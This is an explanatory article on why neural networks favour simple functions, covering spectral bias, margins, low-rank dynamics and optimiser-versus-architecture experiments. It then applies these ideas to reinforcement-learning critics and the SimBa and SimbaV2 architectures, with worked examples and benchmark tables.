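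### Why slow patterns come first

Spectral bias is the preference that theorists can derive most directly. Take a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be its error on training example $i$. If training reduces half the sum of the squared errors in very small steps of size $\eta$, the parameters change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j e_j \nabla f(x_j)$$

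where $\nabla f(x_j)$ lists how strongly the output for $x_j$ responds to each parameter. Any change in the parameters also shifts the outputs for the other examples, so the errors change at the rate

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j K_{ij}\, e_j, \quad \text{where } K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

The matrix $K$ is the network's kernel. Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how far a training step on example $j$ moves the output for example $i$. In an extremely wide network $K$ barely changes during training, and one can split the errors into the eigenvectors of $K$, which are patterns of error across the examples that $K$ rescales without mixing. Pattern $k$ then shrinks on its own schedule, which depends only on its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$:

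$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\, e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$$

High-frequency patterns usually have small eigenvalues because a training step on one input also moves the outputs for nearby inputs. In a low-frequency pattern, the errors on nearby inputs have the same sign, so the steps reinforce one another. In a high-frequency pattern, the errors alternate in sign, so the steps mostly cancel.

For example, suppose that a step on either of two neighbouring inputs moves its own output by 1 and the other's by 0.98. The kernel has one eigenvector in which both errors are equal ($\lambda = 1 + 0.98 = 1.98$) and one in which they are opposite ($\lambda = 1 - 0.98 = 0.02$). Let the targets be 1 and 0, let the network start by outputting 0 for both inputs, and let $\eta = 0.1$. At $t = 25$, the shared error has shrunk to 0.7% of its initial size, but 95% of the difference between the errors remains. The outputs are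 0.52 and 0.47, close to the average of the two targets. They reach 0.997 and 0.003 only at about $t = 2500$.

These rates explain the order of learning, but they don't by themselves explain why a network that has trained until every error vanishes should still be simple. In the kernel picture, training reaches the function that fits the examples with the smallest total change from the starting function, where a change of size $c$ in pattern $k$ adds $c^2/\lambda_k$ to the total. With eigenvalues of 2 and 0.02, a change in the faster wave adds a hundred times as much as an equal change in the slower one. The network therefore adds high frequencies between the examples only where fitting the data requires them.

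The eigenvalues come from the architecture and the initial weights. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that in the infinite-width limit, the kernel at initialisation determines the whole inductive bias. Teney and colleagues cite earlier kernel calculations in which the preference for low frequencies appears with ReLUs but not with sigmoidal activations, and varies with depth and the size of the weights. Spectral bias thus takes effect only under gradient descent, but the architecture determines how strong it is and can remove it.

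Design choices also affect the frequencies that large trained models learn. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared two versions of the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt on signals made of a slow wave and a fast one. The version that read its input in blocks of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, and smaller blocks captured more of it. The researchers suspect that the data also contribute, because slow patterns dominate most time series and the weights align with them.

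### Margins, low ranks and flat minima

Theorists have derived other biases of gradient descent without reference to frequency. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites proofs that gradient descent with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, converges to solutions with a large margin, meaning that the boundary between the classes stays far from the training examples. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training continues after every example is on the correct side. An example with a score of 2 in favour of the correct class then contributes about 18 times as much to the weight update as one with a score of 5. The examples closest to the boundary therefore dominate the updates, which move the boundary away from them.

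The same work cites results on low-rank solutions in linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. The layers of such a network multiply together into one matrix, whose rank is the number of independent patterns it can pass on. Suppose that the strength $w$ of a pattern is the product of two equal weights, one in each of two layers, and that its correct strength is $s$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, which gives (with $\eta = 1$)

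$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w)$$

A pattern that starts weak therefore grows slowly at first and then rapidly, and the rapid growth begins sooner if $s$ is large. If two patterns have correct strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at one millionth, then at $t = 3.5$ the first has reached 2.99 and the second only 0.001, so the matrix is practically rank one. The second pattern doesn't reach half its correct strength until about $t = 6.9$.

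Between these bursts of learning, the network stays near a saddle, where the gradient is almost zero although lower losses exist nearby. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends this analysis to nonlinear networks and finds a low-rank bias in the first escape from a saddle. The stages separate sharply only when the starting values are tiny. If both patterns in the example started at 0.5, they would grow almost together.

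Another explanation relies on the noise that SGD introduces by using small batches. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the noise keeps the network out of sharp minima of the loss and pushes it towards flatter ones, which tend to correspond to simpler functions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes an idealised version. If one adds the right amount of random noise to every step, the parameters eventually visit each minimum in proportion to its Bayesian evidence, which depends on its breadth as well as its depth. If two minima are equally deep but one is twice as wide in each of 100 directions, the wider one has about $10^{30}$ times the volume.

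Taken to its limit, though, this argument implies that the architecture supplies the bias. An optimiser that visited regions in proportion to their volume would be sampling from the architecture's prior over functions, restricted to those that fit the training data. Flatness is also hard to define. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

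Training on all the examples at every step removes the batch noise, and Teney and colleagues cite several studies in which this full-batch training worked as well as SGD. They also used it to train the ReLU networks that failed on the harder versions of modulo addition, so batch noise isn't necessary for a simplicity bias. It is less clear whether batch noise improves generalisation. Peleg and Hein (2024) note in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Geiping and colleagues matched SGD with a full-batch method that included explicit regularisation, which may have replaced an effect of the noise.

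### Learning in stages

Nonlinear networks trained on realistic data also appear to learn simple functions first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that, early in training, a linear classifier accounts for most of what a network has learned, and that the network learns more complex functions later. It also describes experiments by Shah and colleagues in which either of two input features was enough to predict the label. One feature required only a single threshold, while the other required a rule that split its range into slabs. The networks relied on the single-threshold feature even when the other offered a larger margin. If training only maximised the margin, they would have relied on the other feature, so at least in this case another bias is stronger.

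*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that a few prominent neurons can come to dominate a small network's behaviour, and that this dominance can become extreme as the loss approaches zero. The proof leads to a hypothesis that networks trained to a very low loss may be harder to fine-tune on new tasks.

Increasing the amount of data, rather than the training time, can produce a similar progression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the true rule takes 100 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter message once there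 are more than about 190 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched features in the same order as a learner that always chose the shortest message. The account predicts when a learner should give up a simple rule, but it is compatible with the bias coming from training or from another source.

### Networks that fit by chance

If gradient descent supplies the bias, networks that fit the training data by chance should generalise badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their guess-and-check method draws every weight uniformly at random and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training examples correctly. This is practical only for tiny problems, since a random labelling of 16 examples from two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. For larger problems they used other searches that need no gradients.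 The paper covers MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 training examples in ten classes, and a 12-layer residual network trained on five images per class.

Chiang and colleagues found that gradient-free methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's, and concluded that generalisation doesn't depend much on the optimiser. Guess-and-check is the cleanest test of this conclusion because it draws each set of weights independently. The other methods still move step by step from a starting point towards a lower loss, and could have biases of their own.

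Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison and traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 images. When every weight was drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation that scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy barely changed.

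The large initial weights handicapped SGD because they produce large outputs. Once these have the right sign, the loss and its gradient are tiny, and SGD nearly stops with the boundary still close to the examples. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases never changes the predicted class. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already made no training errors. Further training improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them.

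On this task, the architecture raises accuracy from chance (50%) to about 83%, and properly initialised training removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors. The relative contributions might differ with thousands of examples, where guess-and-check is impossible.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using LeNet, a multi-layer perceptron and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but width made little difference to accuracy under guess-and-check and didn't change the chance of drawing a network that fit. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. Extra depth lowered accuracy under guess-and-check and either lowered it or made no difference under SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts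 when data are plentiful.

Theory supports a role for gradient descent in wide networks, but less so in deep ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices has to reproduce an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. It proves that as width grows, random weights that fit the measurements generalise no better than chance, while gradient descent still generalises well. Random solutions improve with greater depth. In Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments, by contrast, width made no difference and greater depth made generalisation worse. The results may differ because Peleg and Hein studied a different task and tested only a small range of network sizes.

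Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that random solutions can generalise in ReLU networks of any depth, provided that a much smaller network could produce the correct outputs. For example, a layer of 1,000 units might contain a working network 10 units wide. The 10 useful units must receive almost no input from the other 990, which constrains about 10,000 incoming weights. The other 990,000 weights can take almost any value, because later layers don't use the units they feed. Large networks that contain the small solution therefore fill a relatively large share of the parameter space.

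With a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a large one of width $W$ and depth $D$, the error after $n$ examples is at most of the order of $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1000$ and $D = 10$, ignoring those factors and constants, the bound starts to be informative at around 300,000 examples, far fewer than the large network's roughly nine million parameters. But the bound weakens as the network gets wider, and wrong labels weaken it further. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound is of the order of $W\epsilon$, which guarantees nothing in this network once one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem shows that random selection can be enough, but it doesn't show that SGD selects in the same way.

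### SGD as a sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two selections directly, using far more training data than guess-and-check allows. They trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, to separate odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run after the first pass without training errors. They identified the function each network had learned by its labels for 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$ possible functions. They then drew a million functions from a Gaussian process that approximates random networks conditioned on the training data.

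The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both the SGD runs and the draws from the Gaussian process. Most of their frequencies in the two samples agreed to within a factor of ten, even though their probabilities were many orders of magnitude above the average of $10^{-30}$. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. SGD's average test error was slightly higher, at 1.88% against 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

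The effects of changing the architecture also persisted after training. On Fashion-MNIST, adding max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) to a convolutional network made the function with the fewest errors more probable, both in the Gaussian process and after training with Adam, a common variant of SGD. The trained networks' average error dropped from 2.25% to 1.96%.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior determines most of what SGD finds and that the optimiser makes smaller differences. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process represents infinitely wide networks, not the ones people train. The two studies also define a fit differently. In the main MNIST comparison, the Gaussian process had to produce outputs near 1 or −1, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the correct sign. The Gaussian process may therefore include some of the preference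 for large margins that Peleg and Hein credit to SGD. A version that required only the correct sign still showed a strong correlation, but a looser one, which Mingard and colleagues attribute to an extra approximation in the calculation.

They also tested the kernel picture by sampling from an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimal steps. Its average error was similar (1.69%), but ten million samples missed functions that about a third of the SGD runs produced. The exponential decay derived above is therefore a useful guide to which patterns a network learns first, but it only partly describes which function an ordinary network ends with.

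### Starting from a complex function

A network that starts with a complex function can end with a simple one after enough training, which suggests that the starting point is not all that matters. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks on rapidly varying waves, then on slower waves in a different direction. At first both kept some of the high frequencies, and the tanh networks kept much more. With enough further training, the effect of the first task disappeared, and the functions were as simple as the architecture would normally produce.

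In a variation, they shuffled the weights within each layer after the first task, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. The tanh networks still showed a high-frequency bias, but the ReLU networks no longer did. A ReLU network seems to store a complex function in precise combinations of weights that later training easily breaks up, while a tanh network stores part of it in the size of its weights.

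Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that the architecture causes the functions' complexity both at initialisation and after training. They call the results preliminary and give no figures for them. The experiment rules out the starting function as the sole cause of the complexity after training. But gradient descent made the functions simple again, so the experiment can't show that the architecture would make them simple under a different training method.

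Another of their results suggests that training plays a role. When they trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph from some of its pixels, the size of the initial weights affected the reconstruction, although it has no effect on the complexity of random ReLU networks. They suspect that large initial weights make complex functions harder to reach. Peleg and Hein's comparison of initialisations shows the same difference between trained and random networks in a classification task.

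### What each view implies for agents

If the architecture sets the bias, adding layer normalisation and residual connections should change what an agent learns under almost any optimiser, and measurements of untrained networks should predict the direction of the change. The max-pooling result shows that this can happen in supervised learning. But the simplicity score would not detect a benefit that appears only with training, like the one Peleg and Hein found for width. Lee and colleagues combine the two views by citing *Neural Redshift* for the claim that layer normalisation and residual connections guide optimisation towards flatter regions, though *Neural Redshift* does not measure flatness.

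If training supplies the bias, results from supervised learning may not carry over to a critic, because the derivation of spectral bias assumes fixed targets, and a critic's targets move with its own estimates. Consider a single record with state $s$ and next state $s'$, leaving out the actions, the bonus for varied actions and the lagging copy of the critic. The error is $\delta = r + \gamma f(s') - f(s)$. A training step raises $f(s)$ in proportion to $K(s,s)$, but it also changes $f(s')$ in proportion to $K(s',s)$, which moves the target:

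$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\eta\left(K(s,s) - \gamma K(s',s)\right)\delta$$

Suppose an update at state $s$ changes the next state's value 0.98 times as much as the current one's, so that $K(s,s) = 1$ and $K(s',s) = 0.98$, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. The error then decays at a rate of about $0.03\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for a fixed target, because the target moves almost as fast as the estimate. If the update changes the next state's value twice as much as the current one's, so that $K(s',s) = 2$, then $K(s,s) - \gamma K(s',s)$ is negative and the error grows exponentially. The target network, a lagging copy of the value network, delays this feedback but doesn't remove it.

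Strong coupling between neighbouring inputs, which makes a network learn slowly varying patterns first, can therefore also slow or destabilise a critic's learning. A critic whose targets keep changing may never train on one task for as long as Teney and colleagues' networks needed to lose their high frequencies. Layer normalisation and residual connections change $K$, so they can affect the speed and stability of a critic's learning whether or not they make its functions simpler.

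## The view that a stronger built-in bias lets agents use larger networks

In supervised learning, larger networks usually perform better by a fairly predictable amount. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for language models in which the loss shrinks in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each doubling of $N$ removes about 5% of the part of the loss that size can affect. Reinforcement learning has not had a trend this dependable. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard networks for agents like SAC have only 0.2 to 0.5 million parameters, and explains that researchers kept them small to avoid unstable training.

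Lee and colleagues demonstrate the problem on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), in which a simulated humanoid has to stand, walk or run. They widened the actor and critic of a SAC agent from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. As the networks grew, the agent's return fell with plain MLPs but rose with SimBa, the team's own architecture.

On this view, a large plain network overfits. It can represent good solutions that a small network can't, but it can also fit intricate patterns in the experience collected so far that don't hold for other states. A strong simplicity bias should prevent the overfitting and keep the benefit of the extra capacity. The bias would then raise the return indirectly, by making larger networks useful.

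### The SimBa architecture

SimBa first normalises the observation, the list of numbers that describes the state. For each number separately, it keeps a running mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over everything the agent has observed. When observation $o_t$ arrives, it computes $\delta_t = o_t - \mu_{t-1}$ and updates both:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_t}{t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{t-1}{t}\left(\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \frac{\delta_t^2}{t}\right)$$

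The network then receives the normalised value

$$\bar o_t = \frac{o_t - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a sensor reads 2, then 4, then 9. After two readings the mean is 3 and the variance is 1. The third reading moves them to 5 and 8.67, and the network receives (9 − 5)/2.94 = 1.36. Lee and colleagues call this running statistics normalisation, or RSNorm. Layer normalisation would rescale all the sensors together at each moment, so a speed in the hundreds would still swamp a joint angle below 1. RSNorm puts each sensor on its own scale.

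A linear layer turns the normalised observation into a list $x^1$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the network. This list passes through the residual blocks. With the MLP inside written out and the biases left out, block $l$ computes

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + W_2\,\phi\!\left(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x^l)\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU. The matrix $W_1$ expands the list from $d$ to $4d$ numbers and $W_2$ brings it back to $d$, a shape borrowed from transformers. The final layer normalisation and the linear output layer follow the last block.

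By default, the critic has two blocks of width 512 and the actor has one block of width 128. A block of width $d$ contains $8d^2$ weights, so each critic block has about 2.1 million and the actor block has about 131,000. On the largest DMC tasks, where the agent controls a simulated dog, the total is about 4.5 million parameters, with about 4% of them in the actor.

### Why a linear path should favour simple functions

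The list $x^1$ is a linear function of the normalised observation, and the residual connections carry it past every block. Lee and colleagues argue that the network therefore applies nonlinear functions only where the task requires them.

A plain ReLU network has no such default. To copy a number $x$ through one layer, it needs two units whose weights match exactly, because $x = \phi(x) - \phi(-x)$. If the weights don't match, the copy has a kink at zero. Random weights almost never match, so every layer adds kinks, and training has to remove those the task doesn't need. A SimBa block doesn't need matched weights, and small corrections distort its input only slightly.

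The path isn't linear all the way to the output, though, because the final layer normalisation rescales the list. Lee and colleagues' reason for including this step has more to do with stability than simplicity. They expect that keeping the outputs on a consistent scale will make the predictions of values and actions more reliable.

Lee and colleagues compared SimBa with two earlier architectures that also use normalisation. BroNet, the network in Nauman and colleagues' 2024 agent BRO, has residual blocks, as SimBa does. SpectralNet uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. According to Lee and colleagues, both place nonlinear functions on the main path from input to output, and neither normalises the values that enter the output layer.

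Every architecture in this comparison used RSNorm, including a plain MLP, and only the critic was widened. Each setting was run five times, each with a different random seed. The MLP did not improve with size, while BroNet, SpectralNet and SimBa all did, SimBa the most. SimBa also had the highest simplicity score, and across the study's architectures, those with higher scores tended to get higher returns. Since the MLP had RSNorm too, normalising the observations isn't enough to make a large critic useful. A fully linear main path isn't necessary to benefit from size, because three architectures with different main paths all did.

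### How much each component adds

To separate the components' effects, Lee and colleagues added them to a plain MLP and trained SAC agents on DMC-Hard, the suite's seven humanoid and dog tasks. They ran each version for a million steps with ten seeds. All versions had about 4.5 million parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. The maximum return on a DMC task is 1,000.

| Added to the plain MLP | Gain in average return |
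|---|---|
| Residual connections | 50 |
| Layer normalisation | 150 |
| All of SimBa's components | 550 |

The gains from the first two rows add up to only 200 points. The remaining 350 must come from RSNorm, from the way the components work together, or from both. Removing any one component from the full SimBa also lowered the return considerably, which suggests the components depend on one another.

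Removing RSNorm lowered the return but raised the simplicity score, which does not fit the simplicity argument well. The choice of input normalisation also matters a great deal. In a test with five seeds, Lee and colleagues replaced RSNorm with layer or batch normalisation (batch normalisation rescales each number by its mean and spread over a batch of inputs) and found little or no gain over leaving the observations unnormalised. Fixing the mean and variance after the first 5,000 samples worked slightly worse than RSNorm. Computing them in advance from an expert's data worked as well as RSNorm, but an agent learning from scratch has no such data.

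A common shortcut is to normalise each observation when it arrives and store the result in the replay buffer. This helped, but less than RSNorm. The mean and variance change during training, so the buffer holds different values for the same state, depending on when the agent visited it. RSNorm stores the raw observation and normalises it whenever the network uses it. Its advantage over the shortcut therefore comes from more consistent training data, which has no obvious connection with a preference for simple functions.

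### Results across algorithms and tasks

If the benefit comes from the network, it shouldn't depend on the details of SAC. Lee and colleagues put SimBa into three algorithms and tested them on DMC-Hard. Averaged over ten seeds, the return rose by 570 points for SAC and by 480 for DDPG, a related actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs a single action instead of a distribution over actions. The third algorithm, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In TD-MPC2 they replaced only the encoder, the part that processes the state, and kept the number of parameters the same. The gain was smaller, 170 points over three seeds, but it can't be due to a larger network.

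They then compared SAC with SimBa against other agents on 51 tasks. MyoSuite simulates the muscles and joints of a human hand, and HumanoidBench simulates a humanoid robot, here without its hands. The table gives the average for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Steps | SimBa | BRO | TD-MPC2 | Plain SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easier DMC tasks | 500,000 | 823 | 834 | 836 | 679 |
| 7 DMC-Hard tasks | 1 million | 706 | 693 | 491 | 136 |
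| 10 MyoSuite tasks (success, %) | 1 million | 74 | 71 | 65 | 61 |
| 14 HumanoidBench tasks | 2 million | 736 | 623 | 788 | 402 |

SimBa's results come from ten seeds, and the other agents' results come from three to ten. The improvement over plain SAC is large and appears in every group. The improvement over BRO on DMC-Hard is much less certain. BRO did better on five of the seven tasks, and SimBa's average is higher mainly because of Dog Run, where it scored 545 and BRO scored 375.

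Lee and colleagues give computation as much weight as return. BRO needs periodic resets (restarting the networks from new random weights), an extra exploration method, and a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns. SimBa reaches similar returns on DMC without any of these and in less computing time. TD-MPC2 did better than SimBa on HumanoidBench but needed 2.5 times as much computation.

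On HumanoidBench, the agent trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates, a common precaution against overestimating values. It used one critic on the other benchmarks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, therefore list SimBa among the methods that change their configuration between benchmarks. The component tests all used DMC-Hard, so this difference doesn't affect them.

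Lee and colleagues also report that SimBa's advantage on DMC grows with the number of inputs. As the dimension of a space rises, a fixed amount of data covers less and less of it, and the network has to fill larger gaps between the states it has seen. A preference for simple functions should then matter more. Grouping their results for single tasks by the size of the state gives these averages:

| DMC tasks | Numbers in the state | SimBa | Plain SAC |
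|---|---|---|---|
| 18 tasks with small bodies | 3 to 24 | 813 | 740 |
| 3 humanoid tasks | 67 | 565 | 248 |
| 2 quadruped tasks | 78 | 918 | 132 |
| 4 dog tasks | 223 | 812 | 52 |

The trend is clear, but it could have other causes. Plain SAC already does well on most of the small tasks, which leaves less room to improve. The larger bodies also have more joints to control, which makes these tasks harder in other ways. On the pendulum task, which has only three inputs, SimBa's lead is 348 points, more than its average lead on the humanoid tasks. Adding irrelevant inputs to an otherwise unchanged task would test the explanation more directly.

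Two further experiments used quite different kinds of learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns only from experience its current policy has just collected, so it has no replay buffer of old data. Lee and colleagues trained it for a billion steps in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Each observation consists of 8,268 numbers. The version with SimBa learned to make iron tools sooner and needed far fewer steps to learn to defeat one of the harder enemies.

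The other experiment used METRA, which is designed to discover many different behaviours without any reward from the task. After 10 million steps with a humanoid, the version with SimBa had learned to reach more of the surrounding area, measured in grid squares. These results show that SimBa is useful for algorithms other than SAC. They are weaker evidence about why it works, because better exploration, more stable training and a stronger simplicity bias could each produce them.

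### Larger critics, larger actors and more updates

In tests with five seeds on DMC-Hard, making the critic wider or deeper generally raised the return, but doing the same to the actor tended to lower it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor's target is simpler than the critic's. The critic has to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, while the actor only has to choose a good one. The same movement may be right in many states even though their expected rewards differ a lot.

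This explains why a larger actor might not help, but not why it hurts. If the simplicity bias protects an oversized network from overfitting, the actor's extra capacity should be wasteful but otherwise harmless. A larger actor possibly hurts because it is trained to maximise the critic's estimate, and a more flexible actor may be better at finding actions whose value the critic overestimates. The asymmetry also isn't universal, since Kim and colleagues use equally large six-layer networks for the actor and the critic in FlashSAC, a later agent.

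Widening the critic helped more than deepening it. Lee and colleagues recommend increasing width first, because each additional block adds nonlinear functions and can weaken the simplicity bias. The advice to widen fits the finding by Teney and colleagues that width had no effect on complexity in random networks. The concern about depth fits their results less well, since residual connections kept complexity low in their networks at any depth. Depth might still make a critic harder to train for reasons unrelated to complexity.

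Overfitting should also get worse when an agent trains more often on the same data. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step, and earlier agents tended to do worse when it was high. Researchers usually attribute this to the networks overfitting the agents' first experiences, and the usual remedy is to reset the networks periodically.

Lee and colleagues trained SAC with SimBa at replay ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its return kept rising with the ratio even without resets. BRO without resets stayed below 300 points at every ratio they tried. With resets every 500,000 updates, SimBa improved further, and at a ratio of 8 it outperformed BRO at a ratio of 10.

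This is good evidence that SimBa tolerates heavy reuse of data, which is what the overfitting explanation predicts. But resets still helped, so the architecture didn't remove whatever problem they solve, and the experiment doesn't identify that problem. A network that has lost the ability to fit new targets would also benefit from a reset, whether or not it had learned an overly complex function. Lee and colleagues measured several signs of this plasticity loss and found that SimBa had less of it than an MLP, so their results are consistent with that explanation too.

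### How SimBa has held up since

The most informative outside test of the main claim, that SimBa makes larger networks useful, is in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ma, Li and colleagues trained SimBa networks of different sizes with SAC and DDPG on the four hardest DMC tasks. Performance declined once the networks were more than twice as wide as the default, or any deeper. The best ordinary SimBa network had about 17 million parameters, the upper end of the range in Lee's first experiment. SimBa therefore raised the limit on useful network size far above that of a plain MLP but did not remove it.

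Ma and colleagues scaled networks further by randomly deleting a fixed share of the connections before training. At about 109 million parameters, the pruned networks scored up to 40% higher than the unpruned ones. At the default size, heavy pruning reduced performance, presumably because too few weights remained.

Pruning also raised the large networks' simplicity scores by 0.3 to 0.4, a big change on a scale where a plain MLP scores 5.8 and SimBa 6.3. This fits the view that a stronger bias allows larger networks. But pruning also meant that fewer units became inactive during training and that updates for different examples interfered less with one another. Any of these three changes could explain why the pruned networks did better. All the experiments start from SimBa, so they don't independently confirm its lead over a plain MLP.

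Other researchers have used the SimBa design without necessarily attributing its benefits to simplicity bias. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) uses the SimBa block in an agent for continuous control, and justifies the residual connections by the stable gradients they provide in deep networks. *V-Simba* (2026) adapts the design for agents that learn from camera images. It combines normalised features with limits on the weights and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, and it reports better results than earlier visual agents. Its conclusion gives the limits on features, weights and gradients as the reason to expect the network to scale, but leaves scaling it to future work.

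By 2026, SimBa was no longer the usual baseline among architectures of this type. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used its successor, SimbaV2, as the main baseline for single tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) repeated a comparison of robot controllers with SimbaV2's changes and larger networks. The actor was 1.7 times as large, and the critic was eight times as large, with over 51 million parameters. All the controllers improved substantially, but the type of critic changed along with the size, so the experiment can't show how much the size contributed.

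Lyu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with newer agents, although they took most of SimBa's scores from the SimbaV2 study and re-ran SimBa only on the HumanoidBench tasks with hands. On 21 easier DMC tasks, the leading agents score about the same: SimBa averages 864, SimbaV2 874 and their own agent, DR.Q, 886, with overlapping confidence intervals. The differences are larger on MuJoCo, an older set of five simulated bodies, where SimbaV2 beats SimBa on all five. On the Half-Cheetah, SimBa scores 9,422, SimbaV2 12,022 and DR.Q 14,775, while TD7, an agent from 2023, scores 17,433.

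DR.Q also scores 15.5% higher than SimbaV2 on DMC-Hard. Lyu and colleagues achieved its gains by training the networks to predict the next state and the reward as well as the return. DR.Q has a replay ratio of 1, doesn't normalise its observations and never resets its networks, so an agent can get top scores on these benchmarks without SimBa's recipe. SimBa's bias may still help, but high returns on these tasks aren't evidence that an agent has that bias.

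FlashSAC shares four authors with SimBa. Kim and colleagues kept the residual blocks but replaced the layer normalisation inside them with batch normalisation, and they report better results than SimbaV2 on a set of 40 tasks. They also added the components to an MLP one at a time, as in the SimBa study, but this time they tracked the sizes of the weights, features and gradients during training. They attribute the agent's stability to keeping all three within bounds.

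## The view that stable training explains the gains

A critic has to keep fitting moving targets, and a network that does this well early in training can get worse at it later. The rival explanation of SimBa's gains is that layer normalisation and residual connections help by keeping the network able to learn. They may also make its functions simpler, but on this view that isn't what raises the return. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this explanation in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Five of the six researchers had worked on SimBa, but they designed its successor, SimbaV2, to stabilise training.

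### How a critic loses the ability to learn

One problem is that the weights grow. Suppose that layer normalisation directly follows a layer, so that multiplying the layer's weights $\theta$ by a constant doesn't change what comes out. The loss then stays the same along the direction of $\theta$, which means that the gradient $g$ is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras, every step of plain gradient descent makes the weights longer:

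$$\|\theta - \eta g\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Training slows as the weights grow. Weights ten times as large must move ten times as far to have the same effect on the output, so their gradient is a tenth as large and each step is a hundredth as large relative to the weights. Adam-type optimisers, which the SimBa experiments used, largely cancel changes in the gradient's size, but a tenfold slowdown remains. SimBa's weight decay works against the weights' growth by shrinking them a little at every step.

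The effective learning rate measures this effect. In the SimbaV2 study, Lee and colleagues define it for a whole network as

$$\mathrm{ELR} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\|g_i\|^2}{\|\theta_i\|^2}}$$

where $\theta_i$ and $g_i$ are the weights and gradient of layer $i$, and $w_i$ is that layer's share of the network's parameters. They tracked it in SimBa's critic on DMC-Hard and five difficult HumanoidBench tasks. It rose in the layers before the output and fell in the output layer, so different parts of the critic were learning at increasingly different speeds. Layer normalisation controls the size of the features but doesn't prevent this drift in the weights.

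Growing features cause a different problem. A critic's last layer usually computes $Q = w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the list of features from the layers below. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents* that if $z$ can grow without limit, so can the value estimate. That estimate is then used to compute later training targets, which makes the features grow further.

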